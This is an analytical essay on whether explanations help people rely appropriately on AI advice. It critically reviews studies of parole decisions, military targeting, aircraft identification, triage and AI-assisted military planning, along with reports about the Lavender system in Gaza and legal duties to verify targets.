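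The written comments are closer to the findings of the earlier officer experiment. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's recommendation, and some participants valued its choice when it agreed with theirs. Twelve lay users said they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow, because working out whether the assistant was right took too much effort. That behaviour is much closer to automation bias, and these users had the least knowledge to rely on.

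### A chart of the AI's bias in parole decisions

In all these studies, the explanation was about the individual case. Daish, Dix and colleagues instead showed people how biased the AI was supposed to be (*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 2026). Forty-eight Americans recruited from Prolific, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which factors contributed to this.

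The profiles came from real criminal records in Florida. The researchers copied each criminal history across Black and white men and women, so differences in the records could not explain why a participant treated the groups differently. They measured fairness as the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. They calculated the same gap for other measures, including the rate of refusing parole.

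Participants could check the recommendations only against the profile, which they also had when they worked alone. The recommendations were right exactly half the time by design. A random number generator produced the charts, so they did not describe a real model and could not help participants decide which recommendations to reject.

The gaps nevertheless shrank, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But participants made far more decisions in some conditions than in others, which alone can shrink the gaps. The bottom row of the table shows the calculated average gap for people with no bias who are right 60 percent of the time.

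| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in rate of refusing parole (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in accuracy expected from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Someone who decides the cases of four Black and four white candidates may well get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points, without any prejudice. With n decisions per group and accuracy p, the gap expected by chance is roughly 0.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n), so it halves when n rises from 4 to 16. The observed gaps shrink in almost the same way as n rises. Even when participants worked alone, the gap in accuracy was no larger than chance would produce, so there was no visible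 bias for the chart to reduce.

The researchers report that they simulated the unequal numbers of questions beforehand and found no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the matter.

They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 percent when participants worked alone to 63 percent with the chart. This is also odd, because overall accuracy stayed at 60 percent. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if a group is right 60 percent of the time, more than half of its pooled refusals must be correct. The average across participants could still be 45 percent if those who refused nobody were scored as zero. Refusing nobody is more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

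Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57 percent) as without it (59 percent), and they found the version with the chart harder to use. The experiment does not establish that explaining bias makes decisions fairer, but a chart describing the bias of a real model could still help people discount its advice in the right cases.

### Person, task and organisation

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), two of whom worked on the officer experiment, have since argued in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* against expecting a general answer about when explanations help. An explanation can make appropriate reliance more or less likely, but so can other influences, which include the person's characteristics, the task and the organisation. In their view, an explanation at its best gives an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. They see limits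 in both general laboratory studies and studies set in a particular line of work.

This is a sensible reading of the Dutch results, but "it depends on the context" can fit almost any finding after the fact. To make the claim testable, someone has to state in advance which contexts should produce which effects. For example, a reason that only repeats common knowledge might make citizens follow more advice, right or wrong, but have no effect on officers. A reason that links to a record people can open should help both groups reject wrong advice.

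An experiment could test this by giving officers and citizens the same cases, with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. Some participants would get no advice, to show what people choose unaided. Others would get advice alone, advice with a general reason, or advice with a reason they could check. The organisation people work in is harder to vary in a survey, but researchers could assign police units different rules, such as having to justify in writing every departure from the system's advice. Selten and colleagues cite research in which Dutch police treated a predictive system as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from it.

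The sample would have to be much larger than those in the studies so far. It would take roughly 3,000 choices, about ten times the 294 in the officer experiment, to detect a 10-point difference between a reason's effect on how often officers follow advice and its effect on how often citizens do. If each person judged ten cases, that would mean about 300 people, and the study would need rather more than that because one person's answers tend to be similar.

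## Military targeting: experiments with Israeli personnel and American cadets

Two military studies each include part of that design. In one, Israeli personnel saw strike recommendations with and without source data, but the researchers measured whether people approved a strike, not whether they were right to approve it. In the other, American cadets answered questions with known answers but received no reasons for individual recommendations.

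In targeting, a decision support system proposes a person, vehicle or building to attack, often with an estimate of how many civilians the strike would harm (collateral damage). An officer then approves or rejects the strike. Approving a wrong recommendation can kill people who should not have been targets, and rejecting a correct one can leave an enemy fighter free to kill others.

### A replica of a targeting system

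The Israeli study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting support system for two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In simulated scenarios, participants assessed intelligence about targets that came from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers compared the two because people might defer more to AI if it seems objective and efficient, or less if they worry about its limits and about who is responsible for its mistakes, according to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

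Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that information from human intelligence officers made participants readier to approve a strike than information from AI did, especially when expected civilian harm was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

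The researchers call the added detail "explainable AI" features. A reader of the paper, commenting on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the detail in the second experiment's strike scenarios as "three points of source data", which makes it a source-based explanation.

Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal and ethical writing on military AI, much of which assumes that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a system proposes. The criticism is fair, because authors in that field have often repeated the assumption without testing it, and results from 2,015 military personnel are far better evidence than a thought experiment.

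But the experiments compared AI advice with human advice, and people can prefer human advice while accepting too much of both. An officer who approved 95 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 90 of 100 proposed by a system would show algorithm aversion by this test, despite approving nearly every strike the system proposed. Ruling out automation bias requires knowing how often the system was right.

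### Higher approval and better judgement

The reported findings cover how willing people were to approve strikes, but not whether those approvals were right, which would be difficult to score. A researcher can decide in advance whether a fictional target is a militant or a civilian, but the officer must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and reasonable commanders can disagree about that.

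An approval rate is a poor measure of officers' decisions, even on the simpler question of whether the target is a militant. Suppose a system proposes 100 people as targets, 90 of them militants and 10 civilians it has misidentified. Suppose also that officers approve 50 strikes when they see only the recommendation and 60 when they also see source data.

| | Approved strikes on militants | Approved strikes on civilians | Total approved |
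|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Source data, officers no better at spotting errors | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Source data, officers spot every error | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Source data, officers accept every error | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The approval rate is 60 percent in each of the last three rows. In the second row, correct decisions rise from 50 to 58 because most proposals are right and officers accept more of them. Officers also approve one more strike on a civilian. Counting all mistakes equally would make this result look like an improvement, which is a worse defect in targeting than in benefit decisions.

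The gap between human and AI advice could also have closed because participants became less willing to act on human advice, or through a mixture of the two. The source data was introduced in the second experiment, so any other difference between the experiments could have contributed, unless the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The abstract adds that the new features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations, but people can think carefully about a recommendation and still judge it wrongly.

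According to the same reader's comment, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. None of these traits is evidence about the target. If vengefulness raises approval, a rise in approval is a poor sign that people are judging better.

There is also a case for keeping some of the reluctance. In the essay, Shereshevsky summarises an argument about restraint in war, made with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law allows armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to attack every one. In practice they hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find or strike so many. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With the AI system, an army could cause far more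 destruction without breaking any rule.

Shereshevsky does not connect this argument with the experiments, but the two are in tension. Officers were reluctant to approve AI-proposed strikes with high expected civilian harm, and adding source data appears to remove this restraint. Whether that is good depends on whether the strikes they were refusing were mistakes, which can't be determined from the approval figures. One remedy that Shereshevsky and Shany discuss is to write the restraint into the rules, either by presuming a system-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold or by allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

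### Source data that people can read but not check

A targeting display might list three items, one of which is that a man's phone contacted a known militant on three dates. An officer can read this and consider whether it is a good reason to suspect him. To check it, the officer would have to open the call records, find out who was carrying the phone on those dates and ask whether the contact has an innocent explanation, for example that the militant is the man's cousin.

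The Israeli participants could at most do the first of these. The targets were simulated, so the display used only material the researchers had prepared, not real intercepts or drone footage. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether source data in a working system would faithfully reflect what produced the recommendation.

Three lines of source data that participants cannot verify may work like the explanations in Kim's experiment, which made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. That effect would be enough to close the gap between AI and human advice, but it would not help anyone catch a misidentified civilian. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it by planting an error in one of the three items, letting some participants open the underlying record, and comparing how often each group rejects the strike.

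Another reader of Schneier's post questioned whether personnel behave the same way when they know researchers are studying them. A survey participant has no queue of targets building up, no superior waiting for an answer and no comrades under fire, and nobody dies if the answer is wrong. The Australian Army Research Centre says critics of military AI worry that people will take less care if they can blame a machine when things go wrong. A survey doesn't test that, because nobody will be blamed for a wrong answer. Most of these differences probably make survey participants more careful than officers in a busy operations room, so the lack of automation bias in a survey is weak evidence of how those officers behave.

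### Cadets who identified aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, used a task with right answers. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had 10 seconds per aircraft in some rounds and 7 in others. In eight of the nine experimental conditions, they then received a recommendation, usually labelled on screen as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the ninth, they received none. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

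The 236 cadets, all from the United States Military Academy at West Point, took part in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education. The public sample came from the researchers' 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the same survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it.

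The advice came without a source or a reason for identifying the aircraft one way or the other. It did come with a line about the adviser, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. This line counts as an explanation only in the broadest sense. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the line described extensive testing (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the comparable members of the public hardly responded to it. (The paper's summary table gives overall rates of changing answers that are about twice those in its text, so the ratio is safer than the levels.)

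Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response would be sensible in real life, where testing usually indicates reliability. It could not help in the experiment because the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other, much as with the certainty scores in Warren's study.

The researchers measured mistakes in the AI-advised trials of the five easier rounds, where participants could check the recommendation by comparing the picture with a guide.

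| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI-advised trials in the easier rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change when AI advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all AI-advised trials, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The bottom row comes from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its 95 percent intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

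Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, because they rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials and followed wrong advice in under 10 percent. The counts don't support this. If the AI was right about half the time, as the design intended, about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, and the 229 trials counted as rejections would be 89 percent of those. But right advice contradicts a cadet only if the cadet's first answer was wrong, and it is hard to believe that cadets who scored 77 percent in practice got nearly nine in ten of these aircraft wrong. In most of the 229, the cadet almost certainly had the right answer already and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer,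 but it also counts many people who agreed with the system as rejecting its advice.

Comparing AI advice with human advice is a better test of aversion to AI. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. The public did so in 12.1 percent with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the cadets showed no sign of the Israeli personnel's preference for human advice. The difference in tasks may explain this. Identifying a wing shape involves no estimate of civilian deaths, and the Israeli personnel's preference was strongest when those estimates were high.

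It is unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Kahn and colleagues favour West Point's teaching on AI and military decision-making as the explanation, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in practice on a choice between two answers, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist a confident adviser. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took part three years apart, and only one had an instructor offering credit.

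How often the AI is wrong also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A targeting system that is usually right, and whose errors people discover much later if at all, doesn't give its users the regular reasons to stay alert that people get from an AI that is wrong half the time on pictures they can check themselves.

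Rejecting a system's output can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A display that helped officers believe the correct system would have saved those lives, so a military should sometimes want explanations that encourage users to accept a system's output.

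### Reports of twenty-second reviews in Gaza

The experiments seem hard to reconcile with the best-known reports of AI in targeting. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer, quoted in an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. Abraham reported that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone.

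Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their characteristics matched those of known militants. Its training data included photographs, phone information and social media connections. Fortune (2024) adds that the data included some Palestinian civil defence workers. It also reports that the list of suspects held as many as 37,000 names at one point, and that intelligence staff knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. If this means one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

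The reported check would have caught few of these errors. Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that officers treated a woman on the list as an error because they knew of no female operatives. But a man listed because he worked in civil defence or had a militant's old phone would have passed the check.

The IDF disputes this account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites both the reports of reviews lasting under a minute and the IDF's reply that its tools only help analysts to manage intelligence. Sharma, in an article from an Indian defence institute, cautions against treating such software as purely offensive when an operator still makes the final decision. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where a team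 of experts weighed the intelligence, risks, military value and legality of a target that a system had located. He was discussing Gospel, a different Israeli system, which reportedly proposes buildings as targets. His description doesn't refute the reports about Lavender, because the IDF could review buildings carefully and still review people hastily.

Kahn and colleagues go further, writing in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification commanders had chosen to require. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. Wolf, however, cites the same investigation, together with Abraham's article, for the claim that the operator checked only whether the target was male. The investigation has therefore not settled the matter. Wolf calls the factual basis debated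 and uses the system only as an illustration, which seems appropriately cautious.

The dispute is partly about who was responsible for any haste. If commanders decided that a score above a certain cut-off was sufficient and told officers to confirm only the person's sex, an officer who spent 20 seconds was following instructions, and automation bias is not needed to explain the speed. Kahn and colleagues make this point in their conclusion, warning that standing procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The two experiments tested individuals who were free to decide as they liked, so the experimental results and the reports about Lavender could both be correct.

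Commanders also set limits on how many civilian deaths they would accept. Mimran, quoted in the NZ Herald, said that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, put the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level member of Hamas. The IDF maintains that its collateral damage assessments follow the law of armed conflict. Whatever the true numbers, an officer given a perfect explanation would still be applying a limit that someone else had set.

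### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is likely part of customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

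The word "feasible" allows states to consider military disadvantages. If officers spend longer on each proposed target, they will process fewer of them, and a stricter standard of proof will let more real militants escape. Wolf interprets a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, though the two need not balance in any exact proportion. States can argue about how much a check would hinder them, but they can't use military disadvantage to justify deliberately attacking civilians.

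Reviewing the 37,000 names reported for Lavender would take about 206 hours at the reported 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Working eight hours a day, 26 people could complete the ten-minute reviews in 30 days. At the same rate, 21 people could keep up with the roughly 1,000 targets a day that AI systems reportedly generated during the war in Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). Qualified analysts may be scarce, and ten minutes may be too short for a difficult case. But if ten-minute reviews removed even a tenth of 3,700 mistaken names, they would spare 370 people, so an army would need a very good reason to call them infeasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse.

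A display of sources can help with some parts of this duty and not others. Wolf divides the process into stages, because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian:

- Officials decide which groups of people are lawful targets at all, such as active members of an armed group.
- They choose a method for sorting individuals, for example analysts working alone or with an AI system.
- They choose the features that mark someone as a member, such as a uniform or a pattern of phone contacts.
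- An analyst or system applies those features to a particular person.
- Someone identifies and locates that person before the attack, which requires similar choices about methods and features.

Sources help most with the fourth stage and the last. An officer can see from call records that the phone changed hands a month ago, or from drone footage that the man being watched is not the man in the photograph. Sources help much less with the third stage. An officer who confirms that a suspect was in a group chat with three militants still doesn't know how many ordinary people were in similar chats. Finding out requires testing the system on people whose status is already known, and the results apply to the method as a whole. Sources about one man also can't settle whether the law allows attacks on everyone in his category.

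A display that shows only the items that raised a man's score can leave out evidence that he is a civilian, such as his job at a hospital.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, though they may take a system's output into account. To make them, an officer needs access to the underlying intelligence, enough time to read it and permission to refuse the strike. A screen can display the intelligence, but commanders have to provide the time and the permission.

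## Military planning: what interface and triage studies show

Planning staffs usually have more time than an officer who reviews a proposed strike, and questioning proposals is a large part of their job. A commander sets an objective, such as getting a supply convoy across a river by Friday. The staff then works out several courses of action, each specifying which units go where, when and with what support. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that a language model could help at nearly every stage of the American joint planning process, from summarising orders to drafting the final plan. Suppose a model proposes crossing at a ford. The staff would then:

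1. check that the proposal meets the objective within the commander's limits;
2. look for its assumptions, for example that the ford is shallow enough for trucks;
3. play out how the enemy might respond, which planners call wargaming;
4. compare it with other courses of action on criteria such as feasibility;
5. brief the commander, who chooses.

An explanation could help most at the second step, because a mistake about the ford would affect the wargame, the comparison and the briefing. The model might link its claim about the ford's depth to an engineers' survey that a planner can open, but no document can settle how the enemy will respond. Perry also suggests using models for wargaming and comparison, but a staff that used the same model throughout could carry one mistaken assumption through every step without an independent check.

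DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015, well before the American military had language models to plan with, and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that its teams tested whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues written as the programme ended, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In one of the programme's studies, people who followed a structured review procedure found more of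 an AI's reasoning flaws, with a smaller share of false alarms, than people who did not. Military planning staffs already have a procedure for critiquing proposals, which may matter as much as what they see on screen.

### Separating explanation from control

Planning software can also let users change its assumptions or rule out options, which makes it harder to test what an explanation contributes. An experiment might compare four interfaces for an AI system that recommends helicopter landing zones, each giving the user more information and more control than the one before. If people chose best with the fourth, the researchers couldn't tell whether the information or the control helped them.

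The simplest interface would also be a poor baseline if it left out facts that people need to choose correctly, such as the slope of the ground. Any improvement over it might show only that people choose better when they have the relevant facts. A fair test of explanation would give everyone those facts and vary only whether the system also showed its reasons.

Explanation and control can help in different ways. Suppose the system recommends a field with a power line across it. A planner who sees that the system ignored power lines can reject the field, while one who can tell the system to exclude every site near a power line may get a better recommendation without knowing why it chose the first. The two features cost different amounts to build and require different training, so a military buyer would want to know which one helped. Researchers could find out by testing each feature alone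 and both together.

### Trust in a triage decision-maker

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. As in planning, experienced people often disagree and no option is clearly right. The defence contractor SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell ran a pilot study of explanations in triage for In the Moment, a DARPA programme on whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that decides as they would.

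Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians with no triage training, 218 from Reddit and the rest from a crowd-work site. Participants read four scenarios and chose whom to treat. They then saw how an artificial decision-maker had handled similar cases. For instance, both cases might include a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the child's injury would differ. The decision-maker made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite one, and participants rated their trust in it on a five-point scale.

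Some participants could press a button to see an explanation of the choice, some saw it by default, and some got none. The table shows the odds of a higher trust rating in each situation, calculated from the paper's regression. The top left cell is the baseline, set to 1.

| | Decision-maker chose the opposite | Decision-maker chose the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
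| Explanation shown by default | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| No explanation | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Agreement clearly raised trust (p = 0.02), much as it did among the Dutch police officers who got recommendations on where to wait for suspects. Having no explanation appeared to lower trust, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the interval ran from a large fall to a slight rise.

The pilot does not show that explanations work better on people who agree with the AI or on people who disagree. Smith and colleagues say in their abstract that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the AI, but their estimates show a larger effect under disagreement. Removing the explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36 percent when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, and by about 10 percent when it agreed. The difference between the two effects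 is not significant either (p = 0.36).

Trust was almost the same whether the explanation was on the screen or behind a button. Participants may have pressed the button and read the explanation, or they may have been reassured that one was available, as some of Kim's participants were by links. Smith and colleagues don't report how many people pressed the button, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

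The pilot did not measure reliance or accuracy. Participants never had to follow or reject the decision-maker's choice, and the scenarios had no correct answers because the programme deliberately studies decisions on which experts disagree. Planners face many such decisions, and it is hard to say what an explanation should improve in those cases. An explanation could still help planners notice a false factual assumption, and an experiment can measure whether they do.

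### Language models and officers on the same problems

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compared AI planning with human planning more directly. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave three language models and six military officers ten battle scenarios from a company that publishes tabletop wargames. The researchers removed names, dates and places so the models could not simply recall what had happened.

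Models and officers separately assessed both sides, proposed moves, responded to surprises such as a supply failure, and explained who would win and why. Annotators then compared each response with 30 facts about the scenario. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how many of those facts a response covered with how much of what it stated was correct.

| | Average score over ten scenarios |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring officer, a captain | 0.893 |
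| Two colonels | 0.879 |
| Two captains | 0.877 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.865 |
| Two second lieutenants | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

The best model came within two points of the best officer. The officers reasoned better about terrain, while Claude was better at tracing how one event would lead to others and at simulating a debate among staff specialists. All three models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

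The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers did no significance tests. Every model and every officer named the right winner in all ten scenarios, which suggests that this part was too easy to show any difference between a new lieutenant and a colonel. At least two of the "historical battles" never took place: a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977, and a Soviet advance in 1969 against militias and NATO-backed paratroopers. The correct answers for these two can only have come from the wargame. The models did not recognise any of the battles, but that is less reassuring if some had no real counterpart.

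Doumanas and colleagues ran each model five times on every scenario and scored only the fifth run. They write in one place that they chose that run because its reasoning was the most complete, and in another that they had fixed the choice before the experiment. If they chose it for its quality, the models' scores are higher than a staff officer who asks once should expect.

The US Air Force has tested planning software at a larger scale in a series of exercises called DASH. In the second, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. That is 400 times faster per plan, the figure a general gave reporters, but the general added that not all of the AI's plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the Air Force's own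 account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was as accurate as humans. The account also describes one algorithm that produced valid recommendations 70 percent of the time and would have exceeded 90 percent after a single adjustment.

The third exercise brought American, Canadian and British operators together with seven development teams. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that 97 percent of the plans from the best AI tools were viable, compared with 48 percent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. Observers saw no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with earlier tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. The gap in viability is large, but it overstates how far an average tool was ahead because it compares the best tools with typical human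 performance.

At these speeds, most of the work shifts from writing plans to checking them. In the second exercise, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 97 percent of those 300 plans are viable, nine are not; if 70 percent are viable, 90 are not. Staff would need five hours per problem to check each plan for one minute. They would instead look at a handful, probably those the software ranked highest. An explanation listing each plan's fuel, timing and assumptions could shorten the check.

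The published figures compare people with machines but do not measure how well people chose among the machines' plans. One American lieutenant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust in the system. For the decision, her trust matters less than whether she could find the faulty 20 percent.

*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. The researchers adapted a commercial platform from the software company Palantir to develop courses of action for a battalion. It produced effective plans for some scenarios written by senior military professionals, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. The poor handling of graphics is a serious gap because staffs plan largely on maps.

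Another study suggests that such outputs often don't show the basis for their answers. Nias, Aryal and colleagues, in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, had people rate 240 language model outputs, including answers about whether to engage or withdraw from another ship. Average ratings were between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility and for giving usable actions, but 2.43 for stating assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so the exact scores mean little. Still, a gap this wide fits the earlier evidence that a convincing answer can have weak support.

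None of these tests compared planners' decisions with and without sources. The Israeli strike-approval experiments did vary source data, but participants judged single strikes, and the reported results do not show who judged correctly. A planning experiment could give staff officers an AI course of action that depends on one false fact, show half of them the document that contradicts that fact, and count how many in each group correct the plan. It would also need plans without errors, because officers who distrust everything would catch the mistakes but also reject good plans.

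### What senior officers say they want

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for high command. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the army used in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust in the technology after each description, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

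Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Trust was 0.31 lower when use of the technology led to the highest number of civilian deaths than when it led to two or fewer. Officers also preferred maximum precision to moderate precision (0.70 against 0.59) and shared human and machine control to full autonomy (0.68 against 0.59). International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China and Russia had also adopted it.

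Lushenko presents these as findings about AI in strategic deliberations, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The scenario only loosely supports this, because officers rated a technology used on a battlefield, not an adviser in a planning room. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree test strategic decisions explicitly.

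Explanations and sources were not among the nine features, so the survey can't show how much officers value them. An explanation of a single output could rarely provide what officers did value. For example, one respondent wanted precision "above 95 percent" for strike systems without an accountable human, and an officer would need test results from many cases to check that. Officers also rated systems whose casualties they already knew, whereas a planner has to decide whether to trust a proposal before anyone knows what casualties it will cause.

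Keeping people in control is the preference most closely tied to explanation. Perry compares language models to junior lieutenants and says control includes a commander's power to override, audit and understand a model's output. Perry also recommends research on a standard score for how well a model's statements can be traced to their origins. Such a score could help a buyer choose between models, but the planner looking at the ford still needs to know how good the particular source is.

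### What an intelligence analyst must state about a source

American intelligence analysts have worked for years under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206, which sets rules for sourcing in finished reports. Under Directive 206, a citation identifies each source, and a source descriptor briefly describes whatever most affects the source's quality or credibility. A source summary statement assesses the sources as a whole and explains which matter most to the main judgements.

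Directive 203 lists the factors an analyst may need to describe, and also covers how to express uncertainty. Applied to the ford, the two directives might produce something like this:

| What the analyst describes | An entry for the ford |
|---|---|
| Origin | An army engineers' survey and one local informant |
| Access and completeness | The engineers measured only the near half; the informant drives cattle across |
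| Age | The survey dates from August, before the autumn rains |
| Motive or possible deception | The army pays the informant for each report |
| Information as distinct from assumption | The engineers measured the depth; nobody has tested whether the river bed will bear trucks |
| Likelihood | Trucks can probably cross |
| Confidence, and the reason for it | Low, because the only measurements are old and partial |

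A link alone supplies at most the first row. A planner who opens the survey can find its date and may notice that it covers half the river, but is unlikely to learn from it that the informant is paid. Links can also make evidence look broader than it is. If three links lead to reports that all repeat the same informant, a planner who opens them will feel surer without good reason. The entry on age matters for anything that can change after it is recorded, including how a building on a target list is used.

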